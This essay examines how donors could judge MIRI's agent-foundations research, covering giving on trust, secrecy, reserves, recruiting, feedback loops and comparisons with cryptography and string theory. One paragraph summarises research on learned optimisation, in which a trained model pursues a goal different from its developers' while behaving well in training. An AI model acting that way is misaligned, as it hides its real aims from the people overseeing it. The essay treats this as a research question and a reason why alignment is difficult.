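There is a case for giving on trust, and it is stronger for mathematics like MIRI's. Donors who insist on a product can only fund work that somebody can describe in advance. MIRI's researchers were trying to find the right questions, and a researcher who could specify the answer in a grant application would already have done much of the work. Researchers also know things about a problem that they can't yet put into words, as Cotton-Barratt found. If every funder demands short, clear steps from money to results, even good ideas that lack them will go unfunded.

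Giving on trust also leaves people free to change their minds. Cotton-Barratt considered whether withholding money might push MIRI towards better research, but decided that doing so would be rather uncooperative. He preferred to give the money and tell MIRI what worried him.

A donor who gives on trust may never find out that the trust was misplaced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor sees a 30 per cent chance that a research group is on the right track. If it is, it has a 20 per cent chance of producing something within five years that an outsider would recognise as a breakthrough, and if it isn't, it has a 10 per cent chance of producing something that looks just as good. If five years pass with nothing to show, the donor should lower the 30 per cent estimate to about 28, which is hardly a reason to stop giving. If the group keeps its results to itself whatever happens, the donor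 learns nothing from the silence and should keep the estimate at 30.

Sabien's examples have the same weakness. The research push that produced nothing may well have been the right bet, but a donor would have seen the same result from a foolish one. On this account, agent foundations succeeded in changing how people talk about agency, which is a real achievement but not the safer AI that donors hoped for. Outsiders could check the claim about calibration if MIRI published its forecasts, as it did for its public mathematics in 2017. It had predicted progress of 1 out of 5 on robust delegation, and later rated the actual progress a 4. But MIRI's staff made both the forecast and the assessment, so donors still had to rely on their judgement.

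When MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new research private, Larks considered how donors should respond. A group that publishes nothing may be guarding dangerous ideas, as MIRI said it was, but it may also have nothing worth publishing or enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets. Funding such a group invites abuse, but refusing to fund it encourages researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. A few large donors could address this by reading the secret work and vouching for it to everyone else, though Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

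A reader of Larks's next review replied that secrecy had changed less than it seemed. Even when MIRI published freely, hardly anyone outside it had checked the work closely, and the few who engaged with it mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. This is probably true, but it is a rather weak defence of secrecy, since it implies that donors had been relying on trust all along. The reader also left out the best counterexample, the favourable review of logical induction that helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give more. That review was possible only because there was a paper to assess.

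Trust in people is also hard to transfer to an institution. Sabien compared MIRI to the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced as they decayed, because different people had championed its projects over the years. Someone who gave in 2015 because they trusted a few mathematicians was giving to an organisation that later employed different people to do different work.

### Cryptocurrency, reserves and donors' influence

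Donors who leave all the decisions to someone else can still stop giving, but that matters only if the recipient needs their money. From 2017, MIRI needed money from its ordinary donors less and less.

MIRI raised $5.85 million that year, about 42 per cent of it in cryptocurrency, and spent just under $2.1 million. In its appeal the following autumn, MIRI (2018) reported that it would spend about $3.5 million in 2018, a level it had not expected to reach until 2019. The extra money had paid for recruitment workshops and more competitive salaries, among other things.

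The generosity of some donors in 2017 also helped MIRI to adopt a policy of secrecy, which left all its donors with less information for judging its work. In the update that explained the policy, MIRI (2018) expected it to make fundraising harder, but thought it was now workable, partly because funding had become less of a bottleneck.

Some donors objected by withholding money. Larks gave nothing to MIRI in 2018, citing the lack of disclosure as well as its large budget and reserves. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser had a target of $1 million and raised about $600,000. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, several donors had said that they disagreed with the nondisclosure policy or felt unable to compare MIRI with other charities without more published research. But MIRI listed eight possible causes for the shortfall and didn't know how much each had mattered. Others included a change in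 American tax law and some supporters' decisions to stop earning money to donate and work on the problems directly.

Cryptocurrency prices were another factor. Cryptocurrency made up 66 per cent of the money raised in the December 2017 appeal but only about 6 per cent in the 2018 one, after prices fell. In 2019 some donors told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price for ether before they gave again. Because income rose and fell for reasons like these, MIRI could learn very little from it about what donors thought of the research.

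Whatever message the 2019 donors meant to send soon made no practical difference. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million a few months later, and in 2021 the anonymous donor gave about 26 times what the whole 2019 appeal had raised. That donor limited how much of the gift MIRI could spend each year, but not what it could spend it on. MIRI did not hold another public fundraiser until December 2025. It had planned one for 2024, but dropped the idea when it found that it would end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. MIRI explained that it had spent less than expected, and that most of its reserves were in stocks and bonds that had done well.

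MIRI aims to hold at least two years' costs in reserve so that it can hire and begin long projects without constantly raising money. Larks thought one year was plenty, because money in the bank could already be doing good somewhere and a charity that doesn't have to persuade donors of its value is freer to go astray. MIRI's savings let it admit in 2020 that its main programme had largely failed, and then spend two years looking for a better plan without laying everyone off. But they also meant that it didn't have to convince anybody that the new plan was a good use of the money.

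In the six years without an appeal, donors lost regular explanations from MIRI as well as the chance to refuse. During the 2015 fundraiser, MIRI had answered supporters' questions in posts every Monday and Friday for five weeks. Soares had also invited donors to decide collectively how quickly MIRI should grow, though they had no say over its direction. When MIRI published a short funding update in 2024, a reader complained that it contained almost nothing about what MIRI had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post was light on detail and said it was reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper call for funds.

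MIRI made that call a year later, when the forum reader asked about outputs and budgets. The appeal raised $3.4 million of the $6 million MIRI wanted, but MIRI reported that two large gifts early in 2026 more than made up the difference.

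## Talent and community as reasons to fund MIRI

Donors who doubted MIRI's mathematics, or couldn't judge it, had two other reasons to fund MIRI. First, it brought into alignment research mathematicians and programmers who might otherwise have done something else. Second, it gave a scattered community somewhere to meet, publish and look for work, and that community then produced other things of value. Both were among Open Philanthropy's reasons for its 2016 grant.

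Talent and community are reasons to fund MIRI even if its theorems are not useful. They therefore appeal to sceptical funders, but for the same reason those funders might have been able to buy the same benefits elsewhere.

### How MIRI found researchers

MIRI began recruiting on a larger scale in 2015. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) described the aim as easing a talent shortage and finding more people who could do "MIRI-style" research. Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) listed six summer workshops, a three-week fellows programme, six research retreats and 36 sponsored events for MIRIx groups, local groups that met to study MIRI's research problems. The workshops and the fellows programme led directly to two job offers. One went to Scott Garrabrant, who joined that December and was first author of the logical induction paper the following year.

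The local groups also did research. In 2016, Evan Lloyd of the Los Angeles group presented a paper on logical uncertainty at a conference on artificial general intelligence (MIRI, 2016). Garrabrant and Abram Demski were two of its six authors. MIRI announced soon afterwards that Demski had accepted a research fellowship, and he and Garrabrant later wrote *Embedded Agency* together. This was probably MIRI's most valuable recruiting for agent foundations.

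The fellows programme had 14 participants in 2016, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), they began with a four-day retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. They then took a two-day course on MIRI's agenda and spent three days doing research together. One full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers had come out of the previous year's programme. MIRI (2018) told supporters that applications rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018.

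When MIRI turned to engineering-heavy research, it needed programmers more than mathematicians. With CFAR, it started AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of four- or five-day workshops with all expenses paid. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists eight workshops that year. One participant had joined MIRI full-time, four had become interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI ran eight more workshops in 2019 and said that its new staff typically came from them, while the summer fellows programme was aimed more at mathematicians (MIRI (2019)). Much of MIRI's recruiting in these years therefore served the engineering-heavy research, so although it was a reason to fund MIRI, it was only partly a reason to fund mathematics.

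Open Philanthropy made the $150,000 retraining grant of 2018 solely to develop talent, so that programmers and other technical people could leave their jobs and spend three to six months preparing for work on AI safety. MIRI spent $54,000 of it that year on two people, one of whom, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI. Buck Shlegeris, who chose the recipients, later reported that two of the first three had finished. Both had reproduced several papers on deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by reward), and one then found a job in AI safety and the other in data science.

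### Organisations that MIRI helped

MIRI had given substantial early support to two groups that Open Philanthropy funded, CFAR and the SPARC summer programme for mathematically gifted school students. MIRI also supported AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on forecasting AI, which published 31 articles and 27 blog posts in 2015.

Much of this community first met on LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. A separate team has run LessWrong since about 2017 and also built the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research to which MIRI contributed. MIRI later helped set up a shared office and other infrastructure for Redwood Research, a laboratory that runs safety experiments on existing AI systems, and for similar groups. Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, wrote that MIRI often sent Redwood researchers and engineers who didn't fit MIRI's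 own "far more unusual and constrained" work.

LessWrong, CFAR and SPARC all began before MIRI made agent foundations its main work in 2013, and MIRI had been trying to build communities since about 2006. This weakens the case for funding the mathematics because of these projects, since donors who gave after 2013 did not pay to start them. Those donors could still reasonably treat the projects as evidence that the people at MIRI were good at starting useful things and might do so again.

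Donors helped pay for a place where people could keep meeting. In 2016, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day colloquium that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. Participants built small test environments for problems such as how to interrupt an AI system safely, drawing partly on ideas from Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and MIRI's Jessica Taylor. The session that attracted the most interest was about specifying what people want from an AI system, but MIRI spent most of its effort on other parts of its agenda.

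### Whether the same people would have come anyway

Open Philanthropy judged in 2016 that supporting MIRI would increase the number of careful researchers in the field. It also thought MIRI generally wasn't drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI laboratories. MIRI's descriptions of its later hires mostly fit that second judgment. Shlegeris had been a software engineer at PayPal, and another recruit had come from a self-driving car company. Two of the 2019 hires had worked at OpenAI, but one had been an intern and the other had contributed to a program that played the video game *Dota 2*. The second judgment became harder to defend as the laboratories built their own safety teams, which gave recruits better alternatives.

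Even if MIRI didn't take people from better places, it may not have added anyone to the field. Bourgon attributed much of the growing interest in AI safety in 2015 to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a Future of Life Institute conference. Someone persuaded by the book might have entered the field without MIRI. The long queue for the fellows programme gave MIRI strong candidates to choose from, but they were interested before MIRI had taught them anything, so the queue is ambiguous evidence that MIRI added people to the field.

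For the retraining grants, Shlegeris said he looked mainly for people who were already fairly sure they wanted to work on AI safety, though he thought a sceptic who wanted to spend months on the arguments might also be suitable. He had met all three of the first recipients while recruiting for MIRI. A stipend could bring such people into the field sooner, but most of them had already decided to enter it.

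The best figures come from CFAR (2019), which was assessing its own work while raising money. By the end of 2019, 12 AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these cases. Three of the 12 had already left, two of them because their positions were internships.

CFAR also looked at 66 alignment researchers at MIRI, two university centres, DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some kind, but CFAR found signs that a workshop had influenced the careers of at least 15. Counting all 38 as influenced would more than double the apparent effect.

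Even the smaller numbers are hard to interpret, because a workshop can contribute to a decision that someone would have made anyway. If AIRCS raised each of the nine people's chance of entering the field by 30 percentage points, it added the equivalent of 2.7 researchers. If all nine would otherwise have entered a year later, it added nine years of work in total. CFAR acknowledged that neither its staff nor the participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without the workshops.

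In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had led them to work on, or take an interest in, improving the long-term future. Most had entered the field fairly recently, and most of the influences they described probably dated from 2015 to 2018. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* put Yudkowsky's writing in the top group of influences and CFAR and LessWrong in a second group, but did not place MIRI itself in either.

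That result understates MIRI's influence a little. CFAR owed its place partly to AIRCS and the summer fellows programme, and Open Philanthropy split the credit for both equally between CFAR and MIRI when respondents named them. It also counted Yudkowsky's writing separately, although he worked at MIRI. But his best-known essays date from before 2013, so they too are a poor argument for funding mathematics. The survey supports the view that people at MIRI were good at drawing others in, but gives much less support to the idea that the mathematics drew them.

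### People MIRI may have put off

Any estimate of how many people MIRI brought into AI safety has to subtract those it discouraged. Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI was undiplomatic and that some of its staff had behaved unprofessionally, and it thought more harm of this kind was possible. The foundation also thought safety research was likely to go best in close contact with advanced machine learning. On that view, losing a machine-learning researcher who avoided the subject for fear of being associated with MIRI might outweigh gaining a new mathematician.

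Some established AI researchers were willing to work with MIRI. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, became its research advisers in 2015. Speakers at its 2016 colloquium included the presidents of two major AI associations. But MIRI had organised the event for scientists who already cared about safety, so their presence is little evidence of how researchers who had dismissed the subject saw MIRI.

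The 2020 survey found a milder version of the same problem. Respondents reported negative feelings and negative effects more often for organisations and writings linked to the "rationalist" community around LessWrong than for others, though some of these still had a large positive effect overall. Rose warned that the survey mostly captured success stories, because people the community had driven away completely were unlikely to be among the respondents. It therefore cannot show whether MIRI attracted more good researchers than it repelled. The foundation's concern in 2016 rested on its own impressions, which nobody can quantify.

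### Cheaper ways to train researchers

A funder who wants to produce researchers can pay for training directly instead of funding MIRI, and Open Philanthropy has supported two programmes that do this. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* describes support for seven doctoral students in machine learning, chosen from more than 180 applicants. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which began later, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy granted $732,631 towards its winter 2023–24 round, which had 63 scholars.

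| Programme | People | Recorded spending | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI research internships, 2018 | 9 | about $170,000 | about $19,000 |
| MIRI retraining grants, 2018 | 2 | $54,000 | $27,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 | 7 | about $1,245,000 over five years | about $178,000 |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | $732,631 from one grant | about $12,000 from that grant |

The averages cover different things. The fellowship paid for five years of a doctorate, whereas MIRI's interns stayed about two and a half months and did some work for MIRI in return. The MATS figure leaves out any money from other sources. AIRCS is missing because MIRI's review of 2018 gives no separate cost for it. MIRI's accounts would show only part of the cost anyway, since CFAR was spending about a third of its staff time on the workshops.

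Results are also hard to compare. MIRI wanted to hire three of its nine interns and had made offers to two. MATS found that 61 per cent of the 36 scholars in a 2024 extension of its programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and that 75 per cent had published some kind of result. These scholars had stayed on after the main programme, so they were probably more committed than the average participant. They were also looking for work when the field had far more jobs than in 2016.

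A funder whose only goal was to produce new alignment researchers would have had little reason to support MIRI in 2024, but there were far fewer alternatives in 2015. A programme like MATS needs experienced mentors, and few people had then worked on alignment long enough to teach it. In 2019, CFAR still described technical education in alignment as relatively rare. The talent argument was probably strongest in the years when agent foundations was MIRI's main work, and it weakened as other organisations grew.

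### Whether the benefit depends on the research

In 2019, CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* offered participants a grounding in "the MIRI perspective on AI safety". If that perspective was mistaken, the programme risked misleading able people who could have been doing something better.

CFAR conceded much of this point. It thought its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and it advised donors who saw little value in that research to lower their estimate of CFAR too. By then MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates. It was recruiting mainly for the programme it had begun in 2017, which its leaders would judge a year later to have largely failed. Those recruits may have gained useful experience, but a donor can't count their years at MIRI as a success just because they were working on alignment.

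Other recruits explored ideas beyond MIRI's approach. AIRCS also taught Paul Christiano's ideas, and some of its graduates went to the Future of Humanity Institute, the research nonprofit Ought and OpenAI's alignment team. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) listed posts from the 2019 fellows programme, including John Wentworth's extension of logical induction and Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on whether one AI project could gain a decisive lead even if progress was gradual.

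The best example of a wider benefit is a paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It is about what happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. That goal may differ from the one its developers were training it to pursue, even if the model behaves well during training. Of its five authors, Evan Hubinger had been an intern at MIRI, Garrabrant was on MIRI's staff, and the other three were outside collaborators. Although the paper is about machine learning, the problem it describes is a case of subsystem alignment, one of the four problem areas in *Embedded Agency*. Garrabrant thought the two works were comparably important as explanations of why alignment is difficult.

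This paper is good evidence for funding a research group that is open to newcomers. It is weaker evidence that talent is a separate reason to fund one, because the theory and the recruiting both contributed to the paper. A training programme with no research of its own might have recruited Hubinger without giving him the chance to work with Garrabrant.

### Benefits discovered afterwards

A donor who funded theorems and got a training programme may be glad of the result, but that result doesn't show that the decision to fund was sound. Any institute that employs clever people for long enough will probably help somebody start something useful. To count such benefits fairly, a funder would also have to count unplanned harms and ask what similar people would have done with the same money.

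The evidence that Open Philanthropy acted on these reasons is stronger than for most donors, because it wrote them down in advance. In 2016 it listed the supply of researchers as a reason for its grant. It also argued that MIRI had done good in ways that were hard to predict and would probably do so again. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI planned to use a new general support grant for activities including research, the fellows programme, workshops and internships.

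The argument about unpredictable benefits is much harder to test than the forecast about researchers. If MIRI later helped a useful organisation, that would support the argument, but no particular failure would count against it, because the foundation had not said what kind of benefit it expected or when. The foundation could check the forecast, at least in principle, by asking who had entered the field, what they had been doing before and where they went next. The retraining grant came closest to a direct test because it had a stated purpose and a known cost, but it produced results for only a handful of people.

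## What a feedback loop is, and which kinds MIRI's theory had

Donors could count the researchers who attended MIRI's workshops, but judging whether its theory was good was much harder because the theory had few feedback loops.

A feedback loop is a process by which people learn from the world whether their work is succeeding, soon enough to improve it. In an account of his changing views that Open Philanthropy published in 2016, Holden Karnofsky described it as trying something, seeing how it goes, making small adjustments and trying again many times. A programmer who runs a test after every change has a very good feedback loop. An engineer designing a store to keep nuclear waste safe for 10,000 years can test the steel, but she has poor feedback on whether the waste will stay safe that long.

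A result counts as feedback only if it would probably be different depending on whether the work was succeeding or failing. For instance, a correct proof is evidence of a theory's future usefulness only if useless theories have correct proofs less often than useful ones.

### Five questions about a theorem

Someone looking at a result in agent foundations might want to know any of these things:

1. Is the proof correct?
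2. Is the result new and deep?
3. Does the definition capture the intended concept?
4. Does the theory apply to real AI systems?
5. Does it make those systems safer?

MIRI's theory had strong feedback on correctness. Any competent logician can check a published proof and usually trace a mistake to a particular line. Few experimental sciences have a check this reliable, but a correct proof shows only what follows from the definitions.

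Novelty and depth are harder to judge. A reviewer has to know the earlier literature and have a sense of what makes a problem difficult, and in 2016 few people specialized in logical uncertainty. Outside experts could still form an opinion, and Open Philanthropy asked some of them for theirs.

Researchers could also get some feedback on a definition by working out what it implied in a case where they already knew what a sensible agent would do. The program that chooses between $5 and $10 follows a reasonable-looking rule for picking the better option, but it provably takes the $5, so something is wrong with the rule. Logical induction did well in tests of this kind, since ten desirable properties followed from a definition that its designers had built around two others. It did badly in one test, because a logical inductor can give worthless answers for any finite number of days. Such tests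 can show that a definition is wrong more easily than they can show that it is right. They also depend on people's intuitions about ideal reasoning, which nobody can check against an ideal reasoner.

MIRI got almost no feedback on whether the theory applied to real systems. In his 2018 update, Nate Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction or MIRI's decision theory, and that they weren't supposed to. That is fair for foundational work, but it meant that donors could learn nothing from the lack of users, because MIRI expected none yet even if the theory was on the right track. Soares said that many of MIRI's staff had models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, which left the people doing the work to judge it. He also thought the newer, engineering-heavy research seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did, which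 suggests that even MIRI's researchers had found it hard to tell where to take the mathematics.

Whether the theory made AI systems safer was the hardest thing to get feedback on. Someone would have to build a capable system with its help, see that the system behaved well, and have some reason to think it would have behaved worse without the theory. MIRI wanted the mathematics done before anyone built such a system because its first serious failure might be irreversible. If that is right, the decisive test may come only once, and too late to improve the theory.

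Karnofsky made this point with a thought experiment in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. Suppose the institute had a formal argument that its AI's goals were safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail without feedback loops. The figure was a guess, and he later lost confidence in another important part of the same critique. But the example is a good one, because all 100 people could be right about the proof while the definition of "safe" was wrong.

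### Pure mathematics, cryptography and string theory

Other fields also rely on theory that is hard to test, and they manage in different ways. These are rough judgements of the feedback available in each:

| Question | Agent foundations | Pure mathematics | Cryptography | String theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong, where there are proofs |
| Is the result new and deep? | Some, from few judges | Strong | Strong | Strong |
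| Does the definition capture the concept? | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
| Does it apply to the real world? | Almost none | Not the aim | Strong | Little |
| Does it make anything safer? | Almost none | Not the aim | Some, as attackers may hide their success | Not the aim |

Pure mathematicians have had a long time to develop their standards. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer's questions exposed a serious gap within months, and Wiles and Richard Taylor closed it the following year. Mathematicians also learn which results are deep by seeing which ones others use to prove new results. They don't usually promise an application. In 1940, G. H. Hardy was proud that his work in number theory had no practical use, and cryptographers didn't find a major use for the subject until more than 30 years later.

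Some of MIRI's papers met Hardy's standards for pure mathematics. But MIRI asked for money because of what its theorems would eventually do, and it was working to a deadline, even if nobody knew the date. A paper could meet Hardy's standards and still fail MIRI's if its theorems weren't useful in time.

Cryptographers are closer to MIRI in their aims, because they write exact definitions of security and then rely on them in the real world. Karnofsky quoted the programmer Wei Dai, who feared that someone would prove an AI design safe, but the proof or its definition of safety would turn out to be wrong. Dai pointed out that cryptographers were still making both mistakes after decades of practice.

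Both mistakes have well-known examples. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption, with a proof that it was secure. Many cryptographers took the proof to cover the strongest kind of attack until 2001, when Victor Shoup showed that it didn't. Other researchers soon supplied a proof for the version people were using. The other mistake is harder to find by reading. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to defeat the encryption that protected web traffic without solving the mathematical problem behind it. An attacker could send a server about a million altered copies of an encrypted message and work out the original message from which copies the server rejected as badly formatted. Theorists had already defined security against attackers who can do this, but many engineers thought the definition too cautious until Bleichenbacher's attack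 showed that it wasn't.

Agent foundations had no attacker like Bleichenbacher, because there was no system to attack. Its researchers had to invent their own counterexamples. They were good at it, but this was an easier test of a definition than attacks by outsiders who stood to gain from breaking it.

String theory has the opposite problem from cryptography. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, in the hope of joining quantum physics and gravity in one theory. Physicists have never managed a decisive experimental test of it, but many of them trust it anyway. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, the philosopher Dawid (2017) argued that this trust can be rational.

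Dawid uses "confirm" in a technical sense. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if

P(H | E) > P(H),

that is, if H is more probable given the evidence than it was before. The evidence doesn't have to be something that the theory predicts. It can be an observation about how the research has gone, and he describes three of these:

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have looked hard for another theory that solves the problem and have not found one.
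- **Track record.** Similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed when someone finally tested them.
- **Unexpected explanations.** A theory that people developed to solve one problem turns out to solve others too.

Each of these is more likely if few rival theories could fit the facts, and the fewer the rivals, the better the chance that the known theory is the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists start with a 20 per cent chance that a theory has no workable rival, and that a thorough search would find a rival half the time if there were any. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there is no rival rises to

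0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33 per cent.

If the search would have found a rival only one time in ten, the chance rises to just 22 per cent. Scientists may have failed to find alternatives because they weren't clever or diligent enough, so Dawid thinks this argument needs support from a good track record.

He gives little weight to a theory's elegance or to physicists' gut feelings. He is also doubtful about "mathematical fertility", a theory's tendency to inspire new mathematics. Nineteenth-century mathematicians probably found spaces of many dimensions fertile because they were leaving physical reality behind. The study of agents with unlimited computing power could be fertile for the same reason.

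Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, replied that scientists have always used such arguments to decide what to work on, but that only experiments can make a theory reliable. Rovelli is a leading figure in loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, and he pointed out that supporters of loop quantum gravity also call it the only game in town. Any theory has no alternatives under some set of assumptions, which may be false. He also listed string theorists' failed predictions, including black holes at the CERN laboratory and new particles that its collider didn't find. Even so, one prominent string theorist had put the probability that string theory was correct at 98.5 per cent.

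The two views are closer than this suggests. Dawid says that non-empirical arguments have never settled a question in any field of science, and he doesn't expect them to. Replying to another critic in *Inference*, he argued that they play the same role for theories that experiments have confirmed, because scientists must still assume that no unknown rival fits the data equally well. His favourite example is the Higgs boson, which most physicists believed in long before experimenters found it in 2012. But *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* makes the telling objection that the Higgs belonged to a theory physicists had already tested exhaustively. Dawid's own account allows for this, since he thinks non-empirical arguments become significant only where experiments have succeeded elsewhere in the field.

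MIRI's theory does poorly by that standard. Logical induction did have something like an unexpected explanation in its favour, because ten of its properties came with the other two without extra work. But those ten were on a list of what people wanted from an ideal reasoner, so they support the definition but are little evidence of whether it will be useful. The lack of a rival theory counts for less than it would in physics because so few people had looked for one. There was also no track record of similar theories helping with real AI systems, as Daniel Dewey had found.

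String theory is still the best of the three comparisons, because its supporters and MIRI's both trusted able people whose most important claims nobody could test. But it makes MIRI look better than it should. String theory grew out of physics with a superb experimental record, far more people have worked on it, and some of its supporters made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. Its purpose is also different from MIRI's. Dawid argues that it is worth knowing that a theory is probably right, just as it is worth knowing that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs, but that medicine needs a cure that works. MIRI's donors were much more like people paying for a cure, and Rovelli credits most of the success of modern medicine to doctors who checked whether their remedies worked instead of trusting the arguments for them.

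*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) recommends having many competing theories when tests are scarce, as the only protection against a research programme going bad. Competitors look for flaws in a theory that its supporters overlook, but they can only do this if they can read it.

### The nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

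The reason that attracted the most attention was Soares's worry that the results might speed up dangerous AI. Since nobody can easily predict where a new idea will lead, he favoured delay, possibly for a very long time. MIRI had earlier tried to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Soares acknowledged that the danger was smaller if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, since MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people built it. The worry looks weaker now than it did in 2018, because AI developers have come so far without MIRI's ideas.

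Soares also expected secrecy to make the research faster. Many of MIRI's researchers flinched from new ideas that they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. He also expected them to spend less time explaining their ideas to outsiders. He expected substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would get less outside criticism and find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, but thought the policy would speed up the research significantly overall.

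Outsiders lost some of the best feedback they had. In the same update, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of "tiling agents", one of MIRI's central problems, which is about how an agent can trust its successors. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually, but a year later it still hadn't appeared. Until it did, nobody outside MIRI could check even whether the proof was correct, though mathematicians can normally count on that kind of feedback.

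MIRI still released some of its work on agent foundations under the policy, and one researcher with MIRI funding said that the policy didn't directly affect them and that they made the vast majority of their work public. The secrecy was tightest around the engineering-heavy programme. This was unfortunate for donors, who might have found working software easier to judge than a theorem.

OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told the news site Axios that MIRI's step would be useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

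Some of that data came from Abram Demski, who had worked at MIRI before and after the change. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research. His impression was that this slows it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He also found it hard to see how secret work could do any good. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He still thought some research should stay secret, chiefly work on dangerous AI capabilities.

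This is one person's impression, and Demski admitted to feeling rather burned out by secrecy. We can't know how those years would have gone without it. But he and Soares could both be partly right. Researchers may well have more ideas when they work in secret, but they would find out sooner which ones were bad if they published. A laboratory can make up for some of the lost criticism by running its own experiments. Agent foundations had no working systems to experiment on, so much of the feedback it could get was criticism from other people.

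### A reason to withhold money, or a reason to give it

In 2012 Karnofsky treated weak feedback as a reason not to give to the institute, and one of his complaints was its "resistance to feedback loops". He said its goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. He wanted it to seek more impressive endorsements, or to produce some harmless but clearly impressive innovation, preferably one that could make money. He thought withholding funds would probably do more for its mission than donating, partly because it would give the institute an incentive to improve. He accepted that the case for giving it some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had. People who cared about the cause, he suggested, could save their money for better opportunities later.

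Withholding money works as an incentive only if the recipient can do something about the problem. A successful product would have shown that MIRI's staff were capable, which a donor in 2012 could reasonably want to know, but not that a theorem about ideal agents would make a future AI system safer. A donor who insisted on that kind of evidence would have pushed MIRI towards work that was easier to measure, which others were already more likely to fund.

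The main argument for philanthropists funding work that nobody can evaluate for decades is that it will struggle to get money from companies or universities. Companies pay for research they can turn into products, and universities reward results that other academics recognise. A philanthropist who funds such work is therefore less likely to be replacing somebody else's money, and is free to wait for results.

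By 2016 Karnofsky had moved some way towards this view. He had once thought that feedback loops were necessary for doing much good. After reading about the history of philanthropy, science and industry, he thought they were very helpful but saw some scope for more speculative work without them. He was impressed that Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA had produced great value with very little competition or accountability. He also cited Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple logic to argue for, among other things, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Bentham's conclusions repelled many of his contemporaries, but he now looks remarkably far-sighted.

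The industrial laboratories are weaker support for funding MIRI than they seem. They had little pressure from the market, but an engineer at Bell Labs could see whether a transistor amplified a signal. They show that a funder can do without competition, not that it can do without experiments. Bentham is a closer match because he had nothing to experiment on. But he is one of the most famous thinkers of his age, and many people who reasoned just as confidently from first principles were wrong and are now forgotten. Karnofsky tried to allow for this by looking up famous scientists' opinions on subjects outside their own. He found fewer bad mistakes than he expected, but his search still left out everyone who never became famous. He still thought that much of the effective altruism community gave feedback loops too little weight.

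The work may have no other funders because it is bad, and weak feedback makes that hard to rule out. Weak feedback also makes each success more expensive. Suppose ten projects would each cost $1 million a year for ten years, and exactly one will succeed. A funder who can identify that one after two years spends $20 million on all ten and another $8 million on finishing it, or $28 million in total. A funder who can't tell them apart has to spend $100 million for the same success. The extra $72 million goes to the nine projects that fail, though preventing a catastrophe might easily be worth the higher price.

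## What funders used as signs of progress

Nobody could observe whether MIRI's theorems were making future AI safer, so funders judged the work by proxies, meaning things they could observe instead. A proxy may have little connection with the outcome a funder cares about, or the recipient may be able to improve the proxy without improving anything else.

### Endorsements and general competence

Funders' earliest proxies for MIRI's progress were the opinions of well-known people and the general quality of the organisation. In June 2010, Holden Karnofsky wrote on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend its annual conference to learn more.

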